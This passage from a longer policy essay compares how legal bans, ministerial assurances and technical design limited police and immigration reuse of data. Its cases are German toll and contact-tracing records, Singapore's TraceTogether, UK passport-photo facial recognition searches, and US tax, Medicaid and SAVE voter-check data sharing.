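Parliament has been more willing to allow uses that do not target individuals. The federal government's bill *Entwurf eines Dritten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2023) noted that toll data could until then be used for other purposes only if it was anonymised. The bill proposed allowing pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the identity but may still allow someone to single out a vehicle. Authorities could use this data for statistics on traffic flow and road safety, or to see how full truck parking areas were, and would have to delete or anonymise it within 120 days.

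Toll Collect still tells customers in *Data protection* that all data serve "exclusively for billing". That is slightly too strong, because traffic planners also use the data for statistics. The company is right, though, that the law strictly limits what it may pass on, and police use is banned.

### Police set up their own plate readers

The ban kept police out of the toll records, but it did not stop them from collecting number plates themselves. A truck driver fired at other vehicles on German motorways for several years. The Federal Criminal Police Office installed its own plate readers along some of the routes, recorded passing vehicles and compared the recordings with the times and places of new shootings. Police arrested him in June 2013.

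In 2021 parliament added section 163g to the Code of Criminal Procedure. Under this section, police may scan number plates automatically when they investigate a crime of considerable importance, but only temporarily and at particular places. They compare the plates with those of a suspect or of people connected with the suspect, and must delete the data immediately if there is no match. This is narrower than the method used in 2013, when police did not yet know whose plate they were looking for and had to keep everyone's for a while.

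The toll ban still limited police surveillance, even though police found another way to record journeys. A few readers installed for one investigation record far fewer journeys than a permanent national network. Police also had to set up and justify those readers, whereas toll data would have been available for any truck and any date within the storage period. But the toll law doesn't protect drivers from police readers, even on a road that also has toll gantries.

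### TraceTogether: an assurance without a law

Singapore launched its contact tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. Phones running the app exchanged codes by Bluetooth and stored them. If a user tested positive, they uploaded the stored codes to the health ministry, which could identify the other users. From at least mid-2020, several ministers assured the public that the government would use the data only to trace Covid-19 contacts.

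On 4 January 2021 the MP Christopher de Souza asked in parliament whether police could use TraceTogether data. Desmond Tan, a minister of state, replied that the Criminal Procedure Code let police obtain "any data", including the app's (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). Nobody had changed the law to allow this. As Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* explains, section 20 of the code lets an officer demand computer data the officer considers "necessary or desirable" for an investigation. The government updated the app's privacy statement the same day.

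Besides the app, the power covered SafeEntry, the national check-in system, and BluePass, a tracing device made for migrant workers, according to CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*.

The government first responded by promising restraint, a day after an earlier assurance of the same type had failed. On 5 January the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said that police use was "pretty much restricted to very serious offences", according to The Online Citizen's *TraceTogether data may be produced in court if relevant to case* (2021). He accepted that this restriction was not in legislation and depended on police discretion.

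Three days later the government admitted its error and promised to put the limit into law, in MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), a statement on the digital ministry's website. Parliament passed the law in February. It allows police to use contact tracing data only for seven categories of serious crime:

- terrorism
- murder and other crimes that kill or seriously injure someone
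- kidnapping
- serious sexual offences such as rape
- drug trafficking that carries the death penalty
- offences involving dangerous weapons or corrosive substances
- escape from custody, if the person is likely to cause imminent harm.

During the debate Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the app, took "full responsibility" but argued that it would be "unconscionable" to inhibit police work, according to TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021). If a child has been kidnapped, most people would probably want detectives to look at every useful record. But the app's success also depended on people agreeing to carry it. Giam (2021), in *TraceTogether and police investigations*, warned that police access could reduce take-up and so make the pandemic harder to control.

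Balakrishnan said he had forgotten about the Criminal Procedure Code when he gave his assurances. The Workers' Party (2021), the main opposition party, published a speech asking why nobody else in the government had corrected him for months. That failure matters more than his forgetting, because a system that many officials and lawyers work on should not depend on one minister's memory. Checking the existing police powers before launch would have revealed the problem, and the ministers could then have asked for an exemption or promised less.

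The 2021 law gave people less protection than ministers had first promised but more than they actually had in 2020. Singapore shut down TraceTogether in February 2023 and deleted the identifiable data, except for records that police had used in a murder case from May 2020. The government kept those in case of later legal challenges.

### Luca: a ban that officials ignored

For much of the pandemic, restaurants and other venues in Germany had to record their guests' contact details. Many used Luca, a private app that guests used to check in by scanning a QR code. Luca encrypted the details, and the health office could read them only after the venue agreed to release them. The federal Infection Protection Act also prohibited the authorities from using the data for anything except contact tracing.

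On 29 November 2021 a man suffered fatal head injuries in a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz. To find witnesses, police and prosecutors asked the local health office for the restaurant's guest data. The health office then reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant so that the data could be released (Murphy, 2022, *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*). The encryption worked as designed, but it did not include a check that the infection was real.

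The state's data protection commissioner described what happened next in *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der Luca-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft*. Luca's operator gave data on 21 people to the health office, which passed the data on, and police contacted those people to ask about the incident. The authorities later admitted that this was unlawful, and the commissioner opened supervisory proceedings. He was worried about how both the prosecutors and the health office had handled a law that had changed some time before.

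The request was understandable. A man was dying, the guests were possible witnesses rather than suspects, and police could have asked the same people outside the restaurant. But the harm went beyond the 21 phone calls. DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) reports that politicians warned the case would help groups that opposed all pandemic measures. Contact tracing also works badly if guests start giving false names.

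Other police forces had also asked for contact data. A parliamentary question in Berlin, printed with its answer in the Berliner Senatsverwaltung für Inneres' *Datenabfragen durch Sicherheitsbehörden bei Luca-App-Betreibern und Gesundheitsämtern* (2022), stated that Luca's operators had confirmed regular requests from security authorities despite the ban. Police in Baden-Württemberg had also approached health offices. The Justizministerium Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nutzung von Corona-Kontaktdaten* (2022) shows that the justice minister of Rhineland-Palatinate, which includes Mainz, had to report repeatedly to a parliamentary committee on prosecutors' access to contact data.

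Police in Bavaria followed the ban more closely. After an attempted killing at a bar in July 2021, the injured owner gave police a page of the guest list, thinking the attacker's name was on it. Police had not asked for the page and did not use it, according to a reply published by the Bayerischer Landtag, the state parliament. Police units across Bavaria had received reminders of the ban in writing and in meetings. Those reminders may explain some of the difference from Mainz, although this is only one case and the account comes from the authorities.

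### How the Corona-Warn-App avoided a central store

Germany's official app, the Corona-Warn-App, used an interface that Apple and Google had built into their phones. It could warn people without telling anyone who had met whom:

1. Each phone creates a random key every day and uses it to calculate short codes, which change every 10 to 20 minutes.
2. The phone broadcasts its current code by Bluetooth. Phones nearby store the code with the signal strength, but without a name or location.
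3. A user who tests positive can choose to upload their own daily keys from the past two weeks. The app first verifies the test result, to prevent false alarms.
4. A server publishes these keys for all users.
5. Every phone downloads the keys, recalculates the codes and looks for them among those it has stored. If there is a match, it estimates how close the contact was and how long it lasted, and warns its owner if the risk is high enough.
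6. Phones delete the stored codes after about two weeks.

The comparison in step 5 happens on the phone of the person at risk, so the server receives no record of the contact. If the guests in Mainz had used only this app, police could have found random keys on the server that infected people had uploaded, but not who was at the restaurant. Police could still have seized a guest's phone, but they would have had to identify the guest first, and the codes on the phone would not have been enough to identify the people sitting nearby.

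9to5Mac's *Contact tracing app data misused by police* (2022) says that police could not abuse the Apple and Google interface in the same way because it does not track locations. That is correct, but the more important reason is that the interface, unlike TraceTogether, could not produce a list of who met whom, which would interest police even without locations.

| | Who could identify a user's contacts | Where the data were | What police could obtain |
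|---|---|---|---|
| **TraceTogether** | Health ministry | On phones, then with the ministry after an upload | Any of the data until 2021, then only for seven categories of crime |
| **Luca** | Health office, once the venue released the data | Encrypted on the operator's servers | Nothing lawfully, but a guest list if the health office cooperated |
| **Corona-Warn-App** | Nobody centrally | Contacts on phones only | No names or contacts from the server |

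The design also prevented health authorities from phoning people who had been exposed, checking that they stayed at home or seeing which events had caused outbreaks. This was one reason Luca seemed useful. But in January 2022 Bavaria dropped Luca and relied on the anonymous app. The Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Bayern setzt künftig auf anonymisierte Corona-Kontaktverfolgung* (2022) gave the Omicron variant as the reason. The announcement came two weeks after the Mainz case became public, which may have made the decision easier.

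### A promise, a statute and a design

Singapore's ministers could not have kept their assurance, because the police already had a statutory power that a minister's statement could not override. Both German bans were written into law, but the toll ban has been much more reliable than the Luca ban. This may be partly because of who had to refuse police requests. One national operator holds the toll data and knows the ban well, whereas Luca data passed through hundreds of local health offices that were overworked and used to helping the police. A supervisor could investigate the Mainz case afterwards, but the police already had the information from the 21 guests.

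A legislature can also amend a statute and apply the change to records that already exist, as happened with Eurodac. If the German parliament repealed the toll ban, police could search whatever records the operator held at the time. Repealing the legal protection for the Corona-Warn-App would have given them almost no data. The government would have needed new software, and probably the cooperation of Apple and Google, to start collecting contacts, and it could have collected them only from then on.

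There is no well-known case of police trying to get contacts from the Corona-Warn-App, so the argument for it rests on how it worked rather than on a request it withstood. A toll system cannot copy it completely, because the state has to be able to prove who owes money. A careful design also protects only the data inside its own system, so the Corona-Warn-App would not have protected the check-in data of a guest in Mainz who used Luca on the same phone.

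## British passport photos searched with facial recognition

No British law protects passport photos the way Germany's toll law protects toll data, by blocking the general powers police could otherwise use to seize it. The Home Office, which is responsible for passports, immigration and policing, already had the photos and software that could compare faces, so it began searching the photos when police asked. Parliament never voted on this use, and the department issued its first policy on it in September 2025, about six years after the searches began.

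### How a passport photo becomes searchable

People who apply for a British passport supply a photo to prove who they are. The photo must meet an international standard that requires a clear view of the face, which also makes it well suited to facial recognition. Officials use the photos to check for fraud. For example, software can turn a new photo into a template and compare it with those of existing passport holders to find out whether the applicant already has a passport under another name. The same comparison works with a face from a CCTV camera. Passport counter-fraud officers now run these searches for police, so the new use required no new data or team.

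The passport database contains more than 58 million searchable photos, according to Privacy International's *Revealed*. The immigration database is thought to contain about 92 million, including photos from visa applications and from EU citizens who applied to stay after Brexit. The Home Office keeps passport data for 80 years, so a baby's passport photo could stay on file for most of their life.

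### How a police request works

The Home Office's *Handling facial image search requests from law enforcement organisations* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Police have a photo of someone they cannot identify. They must first check the police databases available to them and try every other reasonable way of finding out who it is.
2. A senior officer, normally an inspector, approves the request. The force sends it to the passport office if it thinks the person is British, to the immigration service if it thinks the person is foreign, or to both if it is unsure.
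3. Home Office staff decide whether the search is necessary and proportionate. It must concern serious crime, national security or a serious risk to life.
4. Staff run the search, and at least two of them compare any match by eye.
5. If they are satisfied, they send police the person's name, date of birth, nationality and passport number, and sometimes a last known address.
6. Police may use the result only for the permitted purposes and must destroy it when they no longer need it.

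Police must try other databases first, a rule similar to the old cascade for Eurodac. The staff who decide whether to allow a search are further removed from the investigation than Eurodac's verifying authority, which can belong to the same organisation as the detectives. But these staff work for the department in charge of policing, and no court or independent body approves searches. Managers check a sample of cases afterwards, and the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, can investigate.

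The definition of serious crime is fairly broad. It covers any sexual offence, and any act that could normally lead to at least two years in prison and involves violence, grooming, online crime or substantial financial gain. The published text sets no minimum level of suspicion about the person in the photo.

The department can also change these rules without asking Parliament. In April 2026 it revised the policy to reflect that immigration staff can give names, dates of birth and sex markers to the police. In August the Home Office (2026) issued a separate policy for its own teams, which allows searches for many more purposes, including customs matters and checking whether someone has obtained anything they are not entitled to. Some of these teams can search immigration photos directly, but only passport staff can search passport photos. One passage of the August policy contradicts its longer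 list of purposes by limiting searches to serious crime, national security and the protection of life.

### How many searches police requested

Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, used freedom of information requests to obtain the passport figures from 31 police forces and the immigration figures from the Home Office.

| | Passport photos | Immigration photos |
|---|---|---|
| **2020** | 2 | Not given |
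| **2023** | 417 | 16 |
| **2024** | 377 (January to October) | 102 |
| **2025** | Not given | 34 (January to mid-May) |

Privacy International says the passport searches have "skyrocketed", which is true up to 2023. The 2024 figure suggests only a small further rise, and immigration searches in early 2025 were running slightly below the previous year's rate. Forces search the Police National Database, which holds pictures taken at police stations, far more often, about 25,000 times a month, so the passport searches of 2023 equal roughly half a day of its use. But each passport search can compare one face with tens of millions of others, nearly all belonging to people with no connection to the case.

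Wilding and Hymas, in *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database*, traced the practice back to at least 2019, slightly earlier than the table suggests. In October 2023 the policing minister, Chris Philp, said police would be asked to search databases such as the passport one for "crime generally", including shoplifting. Wilding and Hymas found that searches increased sharply in the months before his speech, although Biometric Update's *Clandestine facial recognition searches of civil databases by UK police surge* reports that they accelerated after it. The Home Office has since denied using the searches for such crimes, and its current policy would exclude ordinary shoplifting.

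### The legal basis and the challenge to it

The government issues passports under the royal prerogative, powers that ministers exercise for the Crown without an Act of Parliament. The Home Office argues that the prerogative and common law powers also allow it to search passport photos and share the results to fight crime. Immigration photos have a firmer legal basis, because the department can rely on section 21 of the Immigration and Asylum Act 1999 and on regulations that allow officials to use biometric information to investigate offences.

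In 2025 Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, and Nuno Guerreiro de Sousa, a technologist at Privacy International, sent the Home Office and London's Metropolitan Police the formal letters that precede a lawsuit. They argued that the searches had no clear legal basis and called for a moratorium. The Home Office replied that it was working on a policy. The first version, *Handling facial image search requests from Law Enforcement Organisations* (2025), followed on 15 September.

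The challenge depends largely on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Privacy International (2026) explains in its response to a government consultation that any interference with private life must have a basis in national law. People must be able to find the rules and foresee how the authorities will apply them, and the rules must guard against arbitrary use. The September policy partly addresses this objection, but people could not have used it to foresee the earlier searches.

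The campaigners also cite *S and Marper v United Kingdom*, in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2008 that police could not keep the DNA of people who were arrested but never convicted. Privacy International says the ruling effectively rules out a national biometric database without a specific legal framework. That claim goes further than the case, which concerned samples taken from suspects. The comparison still has some force, since most passport holders have never been suspects.

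### Custody photos after the 2012 ruling

Parliament responded to *Marper* with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which limits how long police may keep DNA and fingerprints but sets no such limits for photographs. That year, the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police had acted unlawfully by keeping custody photos of two people who were arrested but never convicted. The court said the police should revise their policy within months, not years.

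Police instead added facial recognition to the Police National Database in 2013, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. Photos that police should have deleted under the court's reasoning could now help to identify suspects. In 2017, five years after the judgment, a Home Office review let people without a conviction apply to have their photos deleted. This left it to people who often did not know that police still had their photos to request deletion.

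The database now contains about 19 million custody images. Liberty, a civil rights group, says millions of them are stored unlawfully and show people who were never charged with an offence. Police have blamed "technical challenges" for the failure to delete photos. Lee Freeman, the national police lead for records management, warned chief constables that keeping potentially unlawful images created a significant risk of litigation, particularly when police used them for facial recognition.

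The custody case is a discouraging precedent for the passport challenge. Police kept the photos even after losing in court because nobody enforced a deadline for deleting them. A ruling against passport searches would be easier to carry out, since the Home Office could refuse requests.

### Error rates by ethnic group

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured the accuracy of the Cognitec software used to search custody photos. The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 images. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

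With no minimum similarity score, the correct person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But software without a threshold also returns candidates when the right person is missing. The laboratory therefore tested two thresholds:

| | Wrongly returned a candidate at 0.8 | Found the right person at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **White** | 0.04% | 91% |
| **Asian** | 4.0% | 98% |
| **Black** | 5.5% | 87% |

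At a match threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black person who was not in the database produced a false candidate about once in 18 searches, compared with once in 2,500 for a white person. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. At 0.9, the software produced no false candidates but missed about 8% of the people it should have found.

A false candidate does not automatically lead to a wrongful arrest, because a trained operator and an investigating officer must both review the results, and police must find other evidence before they act. The people at risk are those in the database who resemble the suspect and, given the figures, they are more likely to be Black or Asian. Human reviewers can reduce the risk, but they start with a list that the software has already skewed.

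Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, found that forces pressed to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. This is worse than an unnoticed defect because police knew about the bias and had an alternative. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises a replacement algorithm from 2027, which it describes as highly accurate and free of bias.

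These error rates do not apply directly to passport searches. The test photos were mostly clearer than CCTV stills, and the passport database is more than 300 times larger than the test database. Its size makes false matches more likely and the two-person check essential.

### The police case

Facial recognition can give detectives a name when they have only a picture, and can help them identify missing or dead people. Passport photos are most useful when the suspect has never been arrested. If a camera records a rapist with no police record, a search of custody photos will fail, but a passport search may succeed. The small number of requests suggests that police have mostly not used the passport database routinely.

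The published results mainly concern other kinds of search. In the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025), the policing minister, Sarah Jones, credited searches of recorded images with 127 arrests after the riots of summer 2024. Live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, led to 962 arrests in London in a year. Privacy International notes that 57% of these were of people wanted on court warrants. None of these figures shows how many crimes passport searches solved, and the government would need that number to justify opening the passport database further.

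### Driving licence photos

The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) also holds a large collection of photos. Police have long used its records for road traffic purposes, and the government's 2025 Crime and Policing Bill proposed wider access for law enforcement. Campaigners feared the bill would allow face searches because it did not expressly exclude photos. Ministers replied that police did not run such searches on licence photos and that the bill would not change this.

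A minister's assurance is weak protection, as TraceTogether showed. A sentence excluding face searches would have settled the matter. The Home Office's search procedure covers only passport and immigration photos, so Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* wrongly implies that police can already ask for driving licence photos to be searched in the same way. However, in the 2025 consultation the government did ask about face searches of "other government databases" in general, which would include the DVLA's.

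### Consultation, court ruling and planned law

The consultation ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. The Home Office conceded that the law was a "patchwork" that gave neither police nor the public enough confidence. It also suggested that systems could let police search passport and immigration photos themselves if police records failed to identify someone. Home Office staff, who now decide on each request, would no longer do so. The consultation asked whether a senior officer or an independent body should approve such searches instead.

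In one survey, 68% of people were at least somewhat comfortable with police searching passport photos. But Privacy International, a civil liberties group, called for a judge to approve each search of a government database in advance. JUSTICE, a law reform group, said police should have access only in exceptional cases, as a last resort and with independent authorisation. Judges could practically approve each search at the current rate of a few hundred a year, but this would be much harder if police searched passport photos as often as custody photos.

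In *Passports*, a parliamentary answer from January 2026, Jones (2026) said that passport photos were not being added to databases for live facial recognition. She confirmed that the passport office may search the photos for police in serious cases.

Three months later the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition. Carlo had brought the case with Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the software had mistaken for his brother. According to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*, the judges found the policy clear and foreseeable enough to meet the Convention's requirements, and the claimants planned to appeal. The ruling did not concern passport photos, but it shows that a detailed policy can satisfy a court even without a specific statute. It therefore gives the Home Office a stronger defence for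 searches made since September 2025 than for earlier ones. A court could still treat a database of almost everyone with a passport differently from a watchlist of wanted people.

On 4 November 2026 the government announced a new law on facial recognition and similar technologies. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes specific powers for police and other public bodies, and an independent regulator. The regulator could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the regulator would have enough resources. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

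Meanwhile, police use of facial recognition is expanding. By 20 November the Metropolitan Police had begun a trial in which 100 officers scan faces with handheld devices, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). Such apps search custody photos, according to the consultation, so they cannot identify most people who have never been arrested. If the new law let police search passport photos directly, and the apps were connected to those photos, an officer could identify almost any passport holder in the street.

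## US tax, health and benefit records used for immigration enforcement

In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people, obtained addresses from tax files and personal details from a public health insurance programme. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), turned a system for checking immigrants' benefit claims into one that checks whether voters are citizens. Congress passed no new law for any of this, and officials relied on older statutes, presidential orders and agreements between agencies. The Home Office had similarly begun searching passport photos without asking Parliament.

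| | Original purpose | New use | Instrument | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tax records** | Collecting tax | Finding people ICE is looking for | Agreement of April 2025 | 1.28 million addresses requested, 47,289 disclosed |
| **Medicaid records** | Running health insurance for people on low incomes | Finding people ICE is looking for | Agreement of July 2025 | Nearly 80 million patients |
| **SAVE** | Checking immigrants' eligibility for benefits | Checking voters' citizenship in bulk | Technical overhaul, with public notices afterwards | More than 60 million voter records |

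### The Privacy Act and tax secrecy

The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from disclosing a person's record, even to another agency, without that person's written consent, unless an exception applies. The most flexible exception is for a "routine use", which the Act defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency must announce each routine use in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and give the public 30 days to comment.

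This resembles European purpose limitation, but the agency that wants to share the data decides which uses are compatible and writes the notice. It can also add a routine use to a system that already holds millions of records. Courts can overrule the agency, but usually only after someone discovers the sharing and sues. A separate exception lets agencies disclose records for law enforcement on written request. The Act protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so it does not cover most of the people ICE wants to deport.

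Section 6103 of the tax code is stricter and protects taxpayers regardless of immigration status. It makes tax information confidential unless the code allows disclosure, and officials who deliberately break the rule can go to prison. One exception, section 6103(i)(2), covers non-tax criminal investigations. The investigating agency must ask in writing and supply the person's name and address. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may then give information only to staff who are "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, who may use it only for that purpose. Being in the country without permission is usually a civil matter, so the exception does not cover ordinary deportation cases.

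### The order on "information silos"

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on eliminating "information silos", the separate stores in which agencies keep their data. It required agency heads to give designated officials prompt access to all unclassified records and to remove internal rules that hindered sharing. It also required "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, including Medicaid. The stated aim of finding waste, fraud and abuse is a good reason to compare payment records across agencies, but not an obvious reason to search them for people to deport. The order could not override statutes and applied only as far as the law allowed.

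Trump had already given a similar mandate to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team meant to cut spending, in the January 2025 order that created it. Its staff gained access to systems at several agencies. When unions and a retirees' group sued over Social Security records, a district judge restricted that access, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE staff see the records while the case continued. DOGE later helped rebuild SAVE.

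### Tax records

The IRS keeps addresses to write to taxpayers. Many immigrants without legal status file returns, using a number the IRS issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number. On 7 April 2025 the IRS and DHS signed a memorandum setting out how ICE could request "addresses of persons subject to criminal investigation" (quoted by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, 2026). The IRS promised to check that each request was complete and valid before searching for an address.

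The IRS-ICE agreement depended on a new reading of a long-standing tax law, section 6103(i)(2). According to Parker Tax Pro Library, a tax reference service, the IRS's own manual said that requests seeking only addresses "do not comply" with that section. An agency must already have an address for a person before requesting one, so the exception mainly helps it find out whether the person has moved. CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* explains that this requirement limits access to the records of people the government has already specifically identified.

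ICE then sent a file asking for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses, and for about 90% of them it matched only the person's name and tax number. In those cases, it checked that ICE's address field contained a five- or nine-digit number that could pass for a postcode, but did not compare the address with the one in its own records.

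Some entries in the address field read "Unknown Address" or lacked a street name. The IRS admitted this in February 2026 and estimated that it affected fewer than 5% of the disclosures, or at most about 2,400 people. The legal condition was meant to show that investigators already knew whom they were looking for, but it had become a check on the format of one field.

One ICE employee received all the results. The government argued that someone could be personally engaged in an investigation that starts with "a high-level view of agency data". Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, a district judge in Washington, disagreed, and on 21 November 2025 she barred the IRS from sharing addresses with ICE under this exception unless it strictly followed the statute.

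The appeals court has ruled for each side once. On 24 February 2026, in a different lawsuit, it refused to block the agreement itself because the statute lets the IRS disclose an address in response to a valid request. It gave little weight to the IRS's earlier interpretation. On 8 September it upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order because the procedure the IRS used left out checks that the statute requires. According to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026), the judges called the complaint that this would hinder law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court" and warned that officials who wilfully broke the secrecy rule could face criminal penalties.

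The two rulings are consistent. ICE can still get an address if an investigator asks about a particular suspect and supplies the address ICE already has. This is practical for a single case, but repeating it for a million would be very slow.

Kollar-Kotelly's order applied only to the IRS, so it did not stop ICE from using the addresses it had already received. A Massachusetts court blocked that use on 5 February 2026. The government appealed, and at a hearing in October the judges suggested that the government's argument could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

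### Medicaid records

The states run Medicaid jointly with the federal government and send patient data to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). For years CMS told patients that it would use their information only to run its health programmes. ICE also had a policy, dating from at least 2013, of not using such data for immigration enforcement.

In June 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began sharing Medicaid data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and the two agencies signed an agreement the following month. The agreement runs from 9 July 2025 to 9 September 2026, according to the California Department of Health Care Services. *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF, says the data include names, addresses, Social Security numbers, ethnicity and race. The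 agreement did not restrict ICE to noncitizens' records.

The government's legal argument relies mainly on a 1952 provision that requires any federal agency to give the immigration authorities, on request, its information on the "identity and location of aliens". California and other states sued. On 12 August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the sharing of 20 states' Medicaid data in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He objected that the agencies had neither given reasons for reversing a policy that patients, doctors and states relied on nor considered the effect on Medicaid. He did not find that the sharing was illegal in itself.

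The agencies then published their reasons. ICE wrote that the interests of people unlawfully in the country deserved "little to no weight". In a second *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), dated 29 December, Chhabria called the documents "hardly masterpieces" but accepted them as grounds for CMS to share the immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people unlawfully in the country. He kept the ban on sharing any other data for the 22 states then in the lawsuit, because the agencies could not explain what else they wanted or why.

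Chhabria applied a weaker test than the EU Charter's. He asked whether the agencies had explained their decision, while a European court would also have asked whether the sharing was necessary and proportionate. CMS's promise to patients had the same flaw as Singapore's TraceTogether assurance. In August, Chhabria doubted that CMS could ever have kept its policy if DHS had objected, given what the statutes required.

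The December order was also hard to comply with. KFF warned in January that the version of the database available to researchers cannot be used to identify people in the country unlawfully. The closest category, patients eligible only for emergency care, also includes some lawful immigrants. The order dealt with this by forbidding CMS to share records it could not separate.

CMS shared them all the same. NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) sets out what the government later admitted:

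- In January 2026 CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens.
- In late May Chhabria paused the sharing. He had warned in April that a government that was not careful enough with the data could not use it.
- In July the government disclosed that CMS had accidentally sent ICE the file on millions of people a second time.
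- ICE deleted the new copy, then found that half a dozen users still had the January one. An ICE official could not guarantee that the agency had found every version.
- ICE had also passed the data to Palantir, the analytics firm, in a Microsoft Teams chat. Palantir said it had purged the file.

ICE said that nobody had used the second copy for law enforcement. But even when a court orders an agency to delete a file, it is hard to check that no copies survive. European governments face a similar problem as they negotiate over DHS's request for their biometric records.

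The government has asked for data on more groups of immigrants. On 3 September 2026 Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have records of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (2026). He told both sides to agree on how to protect others who are in the country lawfully but temporarily. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* adds that he was unsure how his order should apply to people protected from deportation because they arrived as children. The order does not cover states outside the lawsuit. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that a New York judge, in a separate case, declined to stop the federal health department from sharing aid recipients' records with DHS.

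The harm to public health may be considerable. In a 2025 survey by KFF and the New York Times, 14% of immigrant adults said they or a relative had avoided medical care since January because of immigration concerns, as did 48% of those who were probably undocumented. The survey covered fear of enforcement in general, so it does not measure how much of this was due to data sharing.

### SAVE and the voter rolls

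Agencies used the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system to check, one person at a time, whether foreign-born people qualified for certain benefits (Joffe-Block, 2026, *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful*). In 2025 DHS, with DOGE's help, made it possible to check long lists at once, linked SAVE to Social Security data, and added records of citizens born in the United States.

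This is a clear case of function creep in Koops's sense. Bulk searches and a new data source could each be seen as a technical upgrade, but together they turned a check on immigrants into one that covers almost everyone. DHS and the Social Security Administration published the notices required by the Privacy Act only after the League of Women Voters, a voting rights group, and others had sued. The agencies made no changes after tens of thousands of people sent negative comments.

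Officials justified the overhaul as a way to enforce the existing ban on noncitizen voting. By April 2026 states had run more than 60 million voter records through SAVE, which had flagged 21,000 people as potential noncitizens, about one in 2,900. As with air passengers, a tiny error rate could account for many of these flags. If SAVE wrongly flagged one citizen in 10,000, about 6,000 of the 21,000 would be mistakes.

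Some of the flags were wrong. Anthony Nel was born in South Africa and became a US citizen as a teenager when his parents were naturalised. Texas ran its voter list through SAVE, which flagged him and more than 2,700 others. Nel missed the deadline for proving his citizenship and lost his registration, but got it back after renewing his passport. Social Security records can be out of date for people who, like him, became citizens after receiving their Social Security number.

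The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) played down the problem in its *Reply in support of emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay* (2026). It counted four people who had suffered the predicted harm, all in one of the 27 states that had agreed to use the new system, and added that states, not DHS, decide whom to remove from the voter rolls. The low number is relevant, but it probably leaves out people who will learn that they have lost their registration only when they next try to vote. When a state sends a voter a letter with a deadline, it leaves the voter to correct any mistake in the federal database.

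On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan barred the use of the new SAVE, ruling that it broke the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act and the law on administrative procedure. She wrote that Congress had expressly prohibited centralising Americans' identifying data (Swenson and Hussein, *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*, 2026). In her opinion of 8 July, she cited DHS's own records, in which the agency had recognised that the system did not comply with the Privacy Act (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2026).

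DHS argued that it could not obey the ruling because a Florida court had ordered it to honour a settlement over SAVE. EPIC, a privacy group that joined the lawsuit, reports that Sooknanan blamed DHS for the conflict because it had signed the settlement while the case before her was under way. In *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Stay Pending Appeal* (2026), the League of Women Voters likewise accused the agencies of entrenching the system after Sooknanan had voiced doubts about it. The longer a disputed system runs, the more users depend on it, and the government can cite that dependence as a reason to keep it running.

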